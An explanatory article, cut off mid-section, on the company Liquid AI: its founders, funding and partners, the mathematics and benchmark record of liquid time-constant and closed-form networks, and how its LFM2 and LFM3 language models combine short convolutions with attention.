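# Liquid AI and its founders: liquid neural networks, the models sold under that name, and the claims made for them

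## The four founders, their company and its backers

Liquid AI is an American company that trains small artificial intelligence models and licenses them to other businesses. Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus founded it in 2023 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its models handle text, images and speech, and most of them fit on a phone, a laptop or a car's computer. The name comes from the founders' academic research on "liquid neural networks", which they first developed for robots and self-driving cars. In McKinsey's interview *The case for liquid foundation models*, Hasani said that "liquid" stands for flexibility.

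It is unclear how much Liquid AI's products inherited from the research on liquid neural networks, and whether the founders' claims for those networks also hold for the products. Press coverage has tended to assume that the products are liquid neural networks. SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD to build a new type* (2024) described them as based on the liquid neural network idea, and McKay, in *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture*, traced them to the brain of a nematode worm. The newest generation, LFM3, is built from different components. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), the base model has 24 layers, or successive processing steps. Thirteen are short convolutions, which mix each piece of text with the few pieces before it, and eleven use attention, the central operation in ordinary language models. Liquid AI's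 company page lists liquid neural networks and its current models separately, though it labels both "modern recurrent machine learning systems".

A neural network is a program made of many simple units ("neurons"). Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them gradually until the outputs are right. A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another.

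A recurrent network processes its input step by step, updating a memory of fixed size. Liquid neural networks are recurrent networks whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on the input. The transformer, the standard design for language models, instead uses attention in every layer, so each token can draw on any earlier token. This makes it good at picking up a detail from many pages back, but the computation and memory it needs grow with the length of the text, and both are limited on a phone.

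A foundation model is a network that developers train on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Liquid AI calls its models liquid foundation models, or LFMs. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, although the licence may set conditions. A model runs on-device if the user's own phone, laptop or car does the computing, without a data centre.

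### Vienna and MIT

Two of the four founders studied in Austria. Hasani, now chief executive, received a doctorate in computer science from the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) in May 2020, according to the biographies that Liquid AI publishes. Hasani then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Rus's group at MIT, and later held a joint appointment as a principal AI scientist at the asset manager Vanguard and a research affiliate at MIT. Lechner, the chief technology officer, earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at TU Wien and, in 2022, a doctorate at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) under the computer scientist Tom Henzinger. In 2023 ISTA gave Lechner and a colleague, Djordje Zikelic, an award for work on proving that machine learning systems with random behaviour are safe, which is a separate and more mathematical line of research than liquid networks.

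Amini, the chief science officer, holds three degrees from MIT and created its introductory course on deep learning, whose recorded lectures have more than 10 million views. Rus, the senior figure, is a roboticist with a doctorate from Cornell and a MacArthur fellowship. She directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where the four came together. Liquid AI lists her as a co-founder with no executive post.

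Radu Grosu, a professor at TU Wien, wrote the paper that introduced the liquid time-constant network, the original liquid neural network, with all four founders, but he is not a founder of the company. People who summarize the technology's history usually say it came out of MIT and leave out the contribution from Vienna. Hasani himself told McKinsey about "our decade-long research at MIT", although he and Lechner were doctoral students in Austria until 2020 and 2022, respectively.

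### Two rounds of funding

The company launched publicly on 6 December 2023. In its launch statement, Liquid AI (2023) promised foundation models "going beyond" the transformer and a framework that would bring causality, interpretability and efficiency. It had not yet released a model, so these promises rested on the academic work. Stephen Pagliuca, whose family office PagsGroup led the seed round with the venture firm OSS Capital, endorsed them in the same statement, saying that the technology would cost companies much less than transformers and would be explainable where existing models are black boxes.

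Liquid AI put the seed round at $37.6 million. Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that represented the company and is also listed as an investor, reported $37.5 million at a valuation of $303 million. SiliconANGLE reported $46.6 million of seed funding for 2023. The most likely explanation is that this larger figure includes other seed money from the same year, outside the round that the company announced in December, but nobody involved seems to have said so. The job-listings site Simplify's *Liquid AI* gives the company's total funding as $287.5 million, which is the $37.5 million Latham & Watkins reported plus the $250 million that came next.

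The second round, a $250 million Series A, closed on 13 December 2024. Kant's Reuters report, *Liquid AI closes $250 million early-stage funding round led by AMD*, says that the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) led the round and also became a strategic partner. Three seed investors, OSS Capital, PagsGroup and Duke Capital Partners, invested again. McKay gave the new valuation as $2.3 billion, between seven and eight times the $303 million of a year earlier. The newer figure is less well supported. The company's own lawyers vouch for the $303 million, but neither Kant nor SiliconANGLE gave a valuation when they covered the Series A.

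There is no sign of a third round. Simplify still listed the company at Series A in late 2026, with two rounds in total, and none of the announcements in Liquid AI's *News and Updates* from June to mid-November 2026 is about funding. The $2.3 billion valuation is therefore almost two years old and is weak evidence of what investors would pay today.

### Partners, and what is actually running

Some of the company's backers are also its business partners. Hasani told McKinsey that the first financing came from clients "and their strategic investors", but he did not name them. The seed investors included Samsung's venture arm, a fund tied to the consulting group Capgemini, and Tobias Lütke, a co-founder of the e-commerce company Shopify. The overlap is clearer in the Series A. AMD led that round and works with Liquid AI to fit the models to AMD's chips, and Shopify took part in the round and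 then became a customer.

Shopify was also the first well-documented commercial user. The two companies announced a multi-year licence in November 2025, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that the first model, a text model that helps with product search, was live on 13 November. It answers in under 20 milliseconds. Shopify's chief technology officer, Mikhail Parakhin, said in the announcement that no other supplier matched this speed on real workloads. He is well placed to know, but Shopify is a shareholder in Liquid AI. The rest of the agreement was at an earlier stage. Liquid AI said that a jointly built recommendation system had beaten Shopify's previous one in controlled tests and raised the share of recommendations that led to a purchase. The agreement provides for putting this system into production. The companies were still evaluating models for customer profiles, shopping agents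 and product classification. They called the agreement a multi-million-dollar deal but did not disclose the terms.

Mercedes-Benz is the most visible customer. Its *Next Generation in-car intelligence* (2026) announced a multi-year partnership on 23 April 2026, limited to North America and to cars with the third or fourth generation of MBUX, the company's dashboard system. Liquid AI said the plan was to move the main parts of the voice assistant into the car, namely recognising speech, understanding it and reasoning about it. The target for a first production deployment was the second half of 2026.

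They appear to have met it. On 5 November 2026 Liquid AI listed an outside article under the headline "Liquid AI now in Production in Mercedes Cars". Le Fil IA's *Mercedes lance une IA embarquée qui fonctionne même sans réseau* (2026) reports that the rollout in North America began with the E-Class and the CLE, that the S-Class, GLC and GLE are to follow, and that drivers pay no extra subscription. Le Fil IA is a French site whose summaries, in this case of a report by the technology magazine 01net, are written by AI agents and published without human checks, so the order of the car models may be wrong. According to the same summary, the system passes questions that are too hard for the model in the car to larger models in a data centre, which the partners' slogans about independence from the cloud tend to obscure. This fits the original agreement, under which the embedded models were to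 complement the cloud models that Mercedes already used.

Liquid AI's partnerships with chipmakers mostly involve engineering. In August 2025 Liquid AI's *News and Updates* announced that LEAP, its software platform for running models on devices, now supported laptops with AMD's Ryzen processors. The company also timed candidate designs for LFM3 on 14 combinations of hardware and software, including an AMD laptop and a Qualcomm processor. This work shows that the models run on the chips, but not how many people use them.

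The same goes for the largest Qualcomm announcement so far. On 23 September 2026, at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Maui, Liquid AI presented a version of its Liquid Context software for Snapdragon chips. *Liquid AI puts a personal context layer for agents on Snapdragon* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it works. With the user's permission, the software builds a profile of the user's routines and preferences from signals on the device, and updates it in the background on the part of the chip that Qualcomm reserves for AI. It then passes the relevant parts of the profile to the AI agents the user has chosen. The profile is kept on the device, but the agents may run in the cloud, so whatever the user allows them to see can leave the device. Phone makers can build the software in as a standard feature. Liquid AI described its examples, such as an agent that rearranges a parent's meetings when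 a child falls ill at school, as illustrative.

Liquid AI also has two smaller partnerships. Ambarella, which makes chips for cameras and other devices, already offers Liquid AI's earlier vision models to developers and has begun work on LFM3, its AI director Malhar Palkar said at the LFM3 launch. The Mac software company MacPaw announced a partnership in August 2026 intended to bring on-device AI to "millions of Mac users". That phrase describes MacPaw's reach, not current use of the models.

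### From enterprise models to small models for devices

In its 2023 launch statement, the company described "enterprise-grade" models, both general and specialised, and hardly mentioned phones or cars. At the time of the Series A a year later, SiliconANGLE listed three models: one with 1.3 billion parameters for phones, one with 3.1 billion for other devices outside data centres, and one with 40 billion for complex tasks. But the company's main market was still businesses. Kant described the models as an alternative for enterprises to the cloud services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and the company planned to use the new money for versions tailored to industries such as finance, biotechnology and telecommunications.

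Liquid AI turned to on-device models in July 2025 with its second generation, LFM2. Anyone could download the weights (Liquid AI, 2025), and Hasani said the models were "designed, developed, and optimized for on-device deployment on any processor". Later releases have mostly been designed for on-device use too. The LFM2.5 models range from 230 million to 24 billion parameters, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), and the largest uses only 2 billion of them for each token, which keeps it fast enough for a good laptop. The six LFM3 models released in October 2026 all have around 2 billion parameters.

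Liquid AI's commercial argument for running models on devices is partly about cost and partly about competitors being focused elsewhere. The company holds that serving all demand from data centres would take too much money and power, and counts nearly 2.2 billion phones, computers, wearables and cars sold each year that could run a foundation model. Its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Li, an early employee of the data-labelling company Scale AI, gave another reason in Anthony (2026), *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context*, saying that the devices people carry hold the richest information about who they are and what they want. However, a device's computing power cannot be increased after it is sold. Hasani does not expect small models to replace large ones, and in the McKinsey interview he called for frontier models in data centres for scientific discovery and small models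 for everyday tasks.

Liquid AI gives away the weights of its models, but free commercial use of LFM3 ends at $10 million in annual revenue, according to a MarkTechPost article that Simplify reproduces. Companies above that limit, such as carmakers and large retailers, need an agreement with Liquid AI. Device makers can also license Liquid Agent, the company's own assistant.

Liquid AI's models also run in data centres. Shopify needs search results within milliseconds, and the advantage of a small model there is its speed on a server. In October 2026 Liquid AI launched RIPL, software that runs its models on Nvidia's data-centre chips for jobs like this, where a business wants an answer while the customer's request is still in progress. Another article on Simplify lists fraud checks, payment authorisation and advertising as examples.

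## What a liquid neural network is and what it has been shown to do

In the founders' papers, "liquid" means only that a neuron's time constant, the number that sets how fast it responds, changes with the input. In *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) compared liquid networks with older recurrent networks and noted that both have fixed parameters after training. A liquid network uses these parameters, which include its weights, to compute a new time constant at every moment.

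Liquid networks adapt to their inputs while they run, but only by changing speed in ways fixed during training. Their weights do not change after training. The founders' wording can suggest more than this. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Liquid Structural State-Space Models* that liquid networks "learn to adapt to incoming inputs at inference", meaning while they run.

### The equation and where it came from

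A differential equation describes how fast a quantity changes. A cup of coffee, for example, cools at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than the room. If x is that difference in temperature, then dx/dt = −x/τ, where dx/dt is the rate of change and τ is the time constant. After one time constant, the difference has shrunk by about 63%. The smaller a neuron's τ, the faster it responds to new input and the faster the effect of earlier input fades.

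Earlier continuous-time recurrent networks gave each neuron a fixed τ. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, let it vary. Their liquid time-constant network (LTC) follows the equation

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f]·x + f·A

Here x is the neuron's state, τ is its base time constant, A is a learned constant, and f is the output of a small neural network that takes the current input and the states of the neurons. The f inside the bracket speeds the neuron up by changing its effective time constant to τ/(1 + τf), and the f in the last term pulls the state towards A.

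The equation comes from models of real nerve cells. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "liquid time-constant" and started from a standard description of a cell membrane, which stores electric charge and slowly leaks it. The researchers added a kind of synapse that biologists had used to model the leech and two roundworms, *Ascaris* and *C. elegans*. The current through such a synapse depends on the gap between the cell's voltage and a fixed "reversal" voltage, and this gap makes the time constant vary. In the LTC, A corresponds to the reversal voltage. By 2020 the researchers described the model as only "loosely related" to biology. It keeps the form of the membrane equation, but training sets the weights, and a given neuron need not correspond to any cell in a worm.

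### One neuron by hand

If a neuron has τ = 1, A = 1 and a starting state of x = 0, and an input raises f from 0 to 4, its effective time constant falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so it responds five times as fast. If f stays at 4, the state settles at 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, where the two terms of the equation cancel. When the input ends and f returns to 0, the time constant goes back to 1, so the state decays toward 0 more slowly than it rose.

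A computer has to follow this movement in small steps, using a program called a numerical solver. Hasani and colleagues designed one for the LTC:

new x = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f))

With a step Δt of 0.1, the neuron moves from 0 to 0.4/1.5 = 0.267, then to 0.444, on the way to 0.8. The exact value after the first step is 0.315, so the LTC's solver lags a little, but it does not overshoot. The simplest solver, the explicit Euler method, multiplies the current rate of change by the step and adds the result to the current value. With a step of 0.5, it would take this neuron from 0 to 2, then to −1, then to 3.5, moving farther from 0.8 each time. The LTC's solver gives 0.571 and then 0.735 with the same step.

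Like the LTC, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design since 1997, varies its speed of response. Its "forget gate" sets how much of its memory it keeps at each step. Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, treat this gate as an implicit time constant. By their formula, a cell that keeps 90% of its memory at each step has a time constant of ten steps, and one that keeps 50% has a time constant of two. They conclude that the LSTM and the LTC use the same mechanism, developed in different traditions.

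The LTC adds an explicit treatment of time as continuous, which is useful when measurements arrive at irregular intervals. Even this difference fades when developers run a liquid network at fixed time steps. According to *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023), the time constant then no longer works as one in the original sense, and "adaptive gating mechanism" describes it better.

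### Bounded is not the same as correct

Two theorems in the LTC paper give bounds on a neuron's behavior. The first is that the effective time constant always lies between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is the total weight of the neuron's incoming connections and sets a ceiling on f. If W is 4 in the example above, the range is 0.2 to 1. The second is that the neuron's state stays within a range set by 0 and its A values, however large the input grows. In the example, that range is 0 to 1.

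The theorems rule out outputs that grow without limit, which matters for a machine with noisy or faulty sensors. They do not guarantee that an output is correct. A network could satisfy both theorems and still steer a car off the road with small, steady commands. Bounded outputs are also common in other neural networks, such as the LSTM, whose output always lies between −1 and 1.

The proofs depend on f being an S-shaped function that stays between zero and a fixed maximum. Hasani and colleagues also allow other functions, including tanh, which can be negative, and the guarantee can then fail. For example, with τ = 2 and f held at −0.9, the bracketed term in the equation becomes −0.4, and a state that starts at 0 moves ever further from 0 instead of settling.

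Hasani and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that a large enough LTC can approximate any smooth system over a limited time, as closely as desired. In 1993, Funahashi and Nakamura had proved the same for networks with fixed time constants, so this ability is not unique to LTCs. The theorem also does not show that training will find the right weights.

### Results on time series

To test accuracy, Hasani and colleagues trained LTCs and four other models on seven datasets, five times each. The other models were an LSTM, a continuous-time network with fixed time constants, the CT-GRU (a continuous-time version of the GRU, which is a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a neural ODE, in which an unrestricted neural network supplies the whole right-hand side of the differential equation.

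The LTC was best on four of the seven: hand gestures, room occupancy, road traffic and ozone levels. Its clearest win was on traffic, with a squared error of 0.099 against 0.169 for the second-place LSTM. On occupancy it scored 94.63% against 94.54% for the network with fixed time constants, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. It came last on activity recognition, with 95.67% against 97.26% for the neural ODE. On handwritten digits presented as a sequence, it scored 97.57%, while the LSTM scored 98.41%. The LTC also lost to the CT-GRU and the LSTM on electricity consumption.

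In further experiments, the LTC predicted the movements of a simulated running robot with a squared error of 2.308, against the LSTM's 2.500. In a second test on human activity, which used different data, its accuracy was 88.2%, against 84.6% for the best earlier model in the comparison. These are good results for a new design, though the comparisons included no transformer and several of the margins were thin.

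Hasani and colleagues also described weaknesses of LTCs. One is vanishing gradients. The training signal shrinks as it travels back through many time steps, so the network learns little from events far in the past. The researchers wrote that LTCs "would not be the obvious choice" for tasks that need a long memory, and language is such a task. LTCs are also slow and use a lot of computer memory, because the solver may take several steps for every input and training has to store them all. Another known training method needs far less memory, but the researchers rejected it because it introduces numerical errors.

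### Faster successors

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, removed the solver. A closed-form solution is a formula that gives the state at any time t directly, without stepping through the moments in between. They began with a single neuron that has one input and no feedback. Its equation has an exact solution, but that solution depends on the whole history of the input, and no general formula covers an arbitrary history. They therefore used an approximation based on the current input I:

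x(t) ≈ (x₀ − A)·e^(−[w + f(I)]·t)·f(−I) + A

Here x₀ is the starting state and w replaces 1/τ. To derive the formula, they also altered the LTC equation slightly so that the neuron settles at A, which means the neuron in the worked example would end at 1 instead of 0.8. They proved that the formula's error shrinks exponentially with time, although it can be large at the start. The error was small when they put the formula into a trained driving network with 19 neurons, where the output differed from the original's by a mean squared error of 0.006.

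This formula was hard to train, because the exponential term dies away so fast that gradients vanish. Hasani and colleagues rebuilt it as the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC):

x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h

Here f, g and h are three small neural networks that take the input and the state and share their first layers. The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so the result is an average of g and h, weighted according to the elapsed time. If f is 4, the result is 50% g and 50% h at t = 0, and 12% g and 88% h at t = 0.5. The CfC is based on the LTC equation but no longer solves it.

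The size of the speed-up depends on the comparison. The abstract gives a range of one to five orders of magnitude over models that use differential equations. On data from a simulated walking robot, the CfC trained about ten times as fast as the LTC, taking 0.08 minutes per pass through the training data instead of 0.78. Its error was also slightly lower, at 0.643 against 0.662. A transformer did worse than both, with an error of 0.761 and 0.80 minutes per pass. On human activity data, the CfC was about 100 times as fast as the best older model, with almost the same accuracy. The researchers left the LTC out of that comparison, but in the 2020 paper it scored 88.2% on what appears to be the same test, higher than the best CfC version's 87.04%.

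The CfC can still suffer from vanishing gradients, so Hasani and colleagues advised combining it with an LSTM-style memory for long sequences. They recommended it for scarce or irregular data, for small devices and for cases where interpretability matters. For language modelling with plenty of data and computing power, they called transformers "great choices". They published this in November 2022, the year before they founded Liquid AI, which builds language models. When the company later searched for an architecture for LFM2, it did not select the CfC.

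The group tried another route to long memory with Liquid-S4. It builds on S4, a state-space model that updates its memory by a linear rule, x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are now matrices and u is the input. Because the rule is linear, a computer can process a whole sequence at once. Hasani and colleagues changed the rule to x′ = (A + Bu)x + Bu, so that the input also affects how the memory evolves. This adds terms that multiply inputs from different moments. Liquid-S4 averaged 87.32% on the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks with sequences of up to 16,384 items. But Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, reported an average of 87.4% for a model without this change, so the benchmark gives little reason to think that the change is necessary. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, adds that the change requires more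 computation and may make training less stable.

### Two meanings of "expressive"

In the LTC paper, Hasani and colleagues claim "superior expressivity" for LTCs over other continuous-time models, including neural ODEs. Razzaq and colleagues, who use "expressivity" in a different sense, rank LTCs above networks with fixed time constants but below general neural ODEs.

Hasani and colleagues fed a circle into untrained networks with random weights, reduced the neurons' activity to two dimensions and measured the length of the resulting curve, or trajectory. They treated a longer, more tangled curve as a sign of a more expressive network. LTCs produced the longest curves except in some networks with several layers. The researchers also proved a minimum curve length for each type of network. This gives the ranking only limited support, because a type with a higher minimum does not necessarily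 produce longer curves.

Razzaq and colleagues are concerned with expressivity, meaning how many different equations a model can represent. A neural ODE puts no restriction on the right-hand side, so the LTC equation is one of the many it could learn. An LTC cannot represent every equation that a neural ODE can. For example, a neural ODE can describe a quantity that grows without limit, but by the LTC's second theorem, an LTC cannot. The LTC's stability therefore limits its expressivity.

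Both claims can be true, but neither is much evidence of accuracy, because a tangled curve from an untrained network may be useless for a real task. In the seven tests above, the LTC did better than the neural ODE on five datasets and worse on two.

### An outside comparison with LSTMs

In *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) compared the CfC with the LSTM on four tasks. They used the same training settings within each task but trained each configuration only once, so small differences in the results could be due to chance.

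The CfC was slightly better than the LSTM at recognising digits recorded by an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames (99.38% against 99.13%). The LSTM was better at recognising sketches from pen strokes (97.01% against 95.77%) and made fewer character errors in reading handwriting (10.90% against 12.37%), although Thu and colleagues mistakenly describe the CfC's error rate as the lower one. The handwriting comparison was uneven because the LSTM had twice as many units and read each line in both directions.

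The fourth task was to predict sepsis in intensive-care patients. The LSTM raised 151 false alarms, and the larger of two CfCs raised only 2. Thu and colleagues see this as a strong argument for using the CfC in hospitals. However, that CfC caught 10% of the sepsis cases, while the LSTM caught 22%. On the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, the LSTM scored 0.27 and the CfC 0.19. Raising the alarm threshold of any such model reduces false alarms but misses more cases, so a fair test would compare the models with one of the two rates held equal.

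The best result for the CfC came from a test with missing data. Thu and colleagues trained both networks on complete recordings and then removed part of each input at random:

| Accuracy with missing input | None removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-camera digits, CfC | 98.71% | 91.84% | 71.65% | 39.72% |
| Event-camera digits, LSTM | 98.63% | 77.48% | 58.27% | 36.52% |
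| Sketches, CfC | 92.69% | 68.80% | 41.47% | 22.48% |
| Sketches, LSTM | 94.35% | 74.28% | 40.89% | 18.43% |

On the digits, the CfC did much better than the LSTM when 30% or 50% of the input was missing. On the sketches, the LSTM did better at 30%, and the CfC was clearly ahead only at 70%, when both networks misclassified more than three quarters of them. The CfC's advantage therefore seems to depend on the kind of data.

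Razzaq and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the sparse, worm-inspired wiring often used with liquid neurons. They credit it with robustness in unfamiliar conditions, which the founders also tested in drone flights, but find that it does not improve accuracy on large benchmarks with abundant data. Zong and colleagues say scalability is the main thing to improve. The largest CfC model that Thu and colleagues trained had about 6.2 million parameters, while the smallest of Liquid AI's LFM2.5 models has 230 million.

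## What liquid foundation models contain and how efficient they are

From the second generation on, Liquid AI's language models combine short convolutions with attention, which explains much of their speed on phones and laptops. The company did not reach billions of parameters by enlarging the CfC. The first generation is harder to judge because the company disclosed little about it.

### LFM1 and the STAR search

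Liquid AI launched LFM1 in September 2024. The launch post, *Liquid Foundation Models*, described LFM1's building blocks as "adaptive linear operators whose actions are determined by inputs", but did not list the layers or say whether any of them used attention. Outsiders could not check because the company kept the weights private to protect its lead. The company said that "Liquid" in the name "pays homage to our roots in dynamic and adaptive learning systems".

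The post claimed that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was the first "non-GPT architecture" to beat transformers by a wide margin. The model scored 58.55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 45.46% for Meta's Llama 3.2 of similar size. The post also claimed that the models' memory use was "near-constant" as the text grew longer, which is hard to achieve with ordinary attention.

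Two months later, *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024) described how the company looked for new designs. All five researchers, including Amini, worked at Liquid AI. The paper shares much of the launch post's vocabulary, so it is probably the best public guide to the thinking behind LFM1.

STAR rests on a theory of "linear input-varying" operators, which covers most of the layers used in language models:

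yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(x)·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the j-th token, written as a list of numbers, and yᵢ is the layer's output for token i. Tᵢⱼ(x), which the layer computes from the input, sets how much token j contributes to that output. The theory starts from attention, which Thomas and colleagues call a prototype. In attention, Tᵢⱼ depends on how well tokens i and j match. Convolutions and many recurrent layers fit the same formula with a simpler T. The recurrent layers that Thomas and colleagues list all update their memory by a linear rule, so the original LTC is not among them.

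The search imitated evolution. Thomas and colleagues encoded each design as a string of digits, five per layer, and began with 16 designs of about 125 million parameters. They trained each one briefly and scored it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on goals such as a small cache. The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them. The program then paired good designs, swapped parts of their strings, changed some digits at random and repeated the process for 18 generations.

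One of the designs STAR produced, enlarged to about a billion parameters, needed 86 MB of cache for 4,096 tokens. A comparable transformer needed 805 MB, and a hybrid with Mamba layers, a kind of state-space model, needed 136 MB. On a set of standard benchmarks, the STAR design and the Mamba hybrid both averaged 59.0%, and the transformer averaged 57.4%.

### The search behind LFM2

Liquid AI soon changed how it evaluated designs. According to its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), STAR's measures, perplexity and cache size, did not reliably predict how well a model would do real tasks or how fast it would run on a device. For LFM2, the company measured both directly. It trained the candidate designs, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and ran them on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and an AMD laptop, recording the delay before the first token, the time per token after that, and peak memory.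 It discarded designs that exceeded the limits and ranked the others on quality, speed and memory together.

The candidates included gated short convolutions, several kinds of attention, Mamba, and two of the founders' own inventions, the CfC and Liquid-S4. At every model size, the search produced a design combining gated short convolutions with a few layers of grouped-query attention, a common variant in which several parts of the attention layer share stored data to save memory. Adding state-space layers, linear attention or more convolutions did not raise the overall score and usually made the models slower or increased memory use.

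So the founders' liquid designs lost to other candidates, but nobody outside the company knows by how much, because Liquid AI published no scores for individual candidates. Its summary of what failed to help also does not name the CfC. The result applies only to a small model serving a single user on an ordinary processor.

Co-founder Lechner writes in *Flipping the Script* that the search began with a strong transformer in the style of Llama 3 "and evolved from there". He adds that removing the short convolutions altogether caused a significant drop on some internal tests, so they improve results on those tests as well as saving time.

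### A gated short convolution, step by step

The convolution layer in LFM2 performs four operations on its input h:

(B, C, h̃) = Linear(h)

y = B ⊙ h̃

z = Conv₃(y)

o = Linear_out(C ⊙ z)

First, the layer multiplies each token's numbers by learned weights to produce three new lists, B, C and h̃. Second, it multiplies h̃ by B, number by number (written ⊙). B acts as a gate, because values near zero suppress the corresponding numbers in h̃. Third, the convolution replaces each number with a weighted sum of itself and the corresponding numbers from the two previous tokens. Fourth, C gates the result in the same way, and a last set of weights mixes the numbers within each token.

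Suppose at one position in the lists, three successive tokens have h̃ values of 2, 1 and 4, and B values of 1, 0 and 0.5. The first gate multiplies these to give 2, 0 and 2, which removes the middle token. If the convolution weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, from the oldest token to the newest, the sum is 0.4 + 0 + 1 = 1.4. A C value of 2 then doubles this to 2.8.

This layer fits the STAR formula, with Tᵢⱼ equal to Cᵢ·Kᵢ₋ⱼ·Bⱼ, where K holds the convolution weights. But it is quite unlike a liquid neuron, because it has no time constant, takes no account of elapsed time, and retains nothing from more than two tokens back. Together, the ten convolution layers of LFM2-1.2B can carry information only 20 tokens forward, so the model relies on its six attention layers to carry it further.

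### LFM2.5 and LFM3

LFM2.5 seems to differ from its predecessor more in training than in design. AI Beat (2026) reports that LFM2.5-8B-A1B still has 18 convolution layers and 6 attention layers but was trained on 38 trillion tokens, up from 12 trillion.

LFM3, released in October 2026, also changed the layers. Liquid AI tried replacing some of the convolutions with other operators and found that sliding-window attention, which is restricted to recent tokens (here the last 256), gave the best balance of quality and speed. Of the eleven attention layers in LFM3-1.7B, five use a sliding window and six are global, so they can reach any earlier token. The 13 convolutions now cover seven tokens instead of three. The company also added gates to the attention layers that can switch off parts of a layer when they aren't useful.

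A larger share of layers use some form of attention in LFM3-1.7B (11 of 24) than in LFM2-1.2B (6 of 16) or LFM2-2.6B (8 of 30).

### Why the founders moved on

Hasani explained the change in July 2026 in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*. The main obstacle was the difficulty of parallel computation. In a liquid network, each new state depends on the previous one through a nonlinear formula, so a computer has to work through the steps in order. A linear rule avoids this. If each step multiplies the state by one number and adds another, two consecutive steps are equivalent to a single step of the same kind, so a chip can combine thousands of steps in parallel.

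The closed-form CfC removed the solver but not this problem. Hasani said it raised the practical limit from about a hundred neurons to hundreds of thousands, perhaps up to ten million, but that the network still had to run sequentially. Earlier in the same interview, he had said the closed form made billions of neurons possible. He gave the lower figure in reply to a direct question about scaling, and it fits better with what the company later built.

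He also gave a broader reason, that "scaling laws define architecture". In his view, the larger a network becomes, the less built-in structure it should have, which is why attention works so well in the largest models. He said gates, recurrence and convolutions help in smaller models, up to somewhere between 100 billion and a trillion parameters. This is a considerable concession from someone who launched a company to go beyond the transformer. Hasani said this view came from experiments on hybrids of up to 72 billion parameters, far larger than anything Liquid AI has released as open weights. He still recommends liquid networks for simulating physical processes and for tasks that need an answer within microseconds.

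### Are the models liquid?

LFM2 and LFM3 are not liquid under the strict definition in the founders' papers, which requires input-dependent time constants. They contain neither the LTC's differential equation nor the CfC's approximation of it.

Hasani prefers a looser definition, in which the essential feature is that the input controls how a layer acts. This feature does link LFM2 to earlier liquid networks. Liquid-S4 made a state-space model's memory depend on the input in 2022, which Hasani points out was more than a year before Mamba made the idea popular. LFM2's gates also depend on the input, and the *LFM2 Technical Report* names LTC networks as an inspiration. In the interview, Hasani used "liquid input varying" in place of "linear input-varying".

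This definition is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. If input dependence makes a model liquid, then every transformer is liquid, because attention also depends on the input. Hasani acknowledged this, and attention is the prototype in Liquid AI's own theory. Gating also predates liquid networks. The LSTM already had gates, and the work that Thomas and colleagues cite for gated convolutions includes a language model from 2017, a year before the founders introduced the term "liquid time-constant". "Liquid" is therefore best read as a brand name with a real history behind it.

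Some outside writers treat the foundation models as liquid neural networks. Razzaq and colleagues, whose survey is otherwise careful about the mathematics, list LFM2 among biologically inspired liquid networks and write that it "scaled liquid-inspired architectures" to billions of parameters. OODA Loop's *How Liquid AI Is Challenging Transformer Based AI Models* explains the foundation models by describing LTC networks. It also wrongly says that LTC networks adapt by changing the strength of their connections, which stay fixed.

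### Are they transformers?

The founders' best argument that LFMs are not transformers depends on defining a transformer as a model with attention in every layer. The argument is a good one for LFM2, because most of its layers don't use attention. AI Beat also presents the design as a real departure from other models of about 8 billion parameters.

But if a transformer is any stack of layers that relies on attention to connect distant parts of a text, LFMs are transformers. Besides attention, LFM2 uses the feed-forward blocks, normalisation and position encoding found in Llama-style transformers. Liquid AI's own *LFM2 Technical Report* refers to "the LFM2 transformer" in a passage about a search model built on LFM2. Elsewhere it places LFM2 in the lineage of GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with the "non-GPT" label of 2024.

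Few outside researchers seem to have criticised the company's labels by name, and they mostly use other terms. For example, DeepLearning.AI's *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* calls an LFM2.5 model a "hybrid transformer-convolutional neural network". Liquid AI also uses "hybrid", which is the most accurate short description.

### Memory and speed

The hybrid design clearly saves memory. For each token, an attention layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. In LFM2-1.2B each set has 8 groups of 64 numbers, and at 16 bits a number takes 2 bytes:

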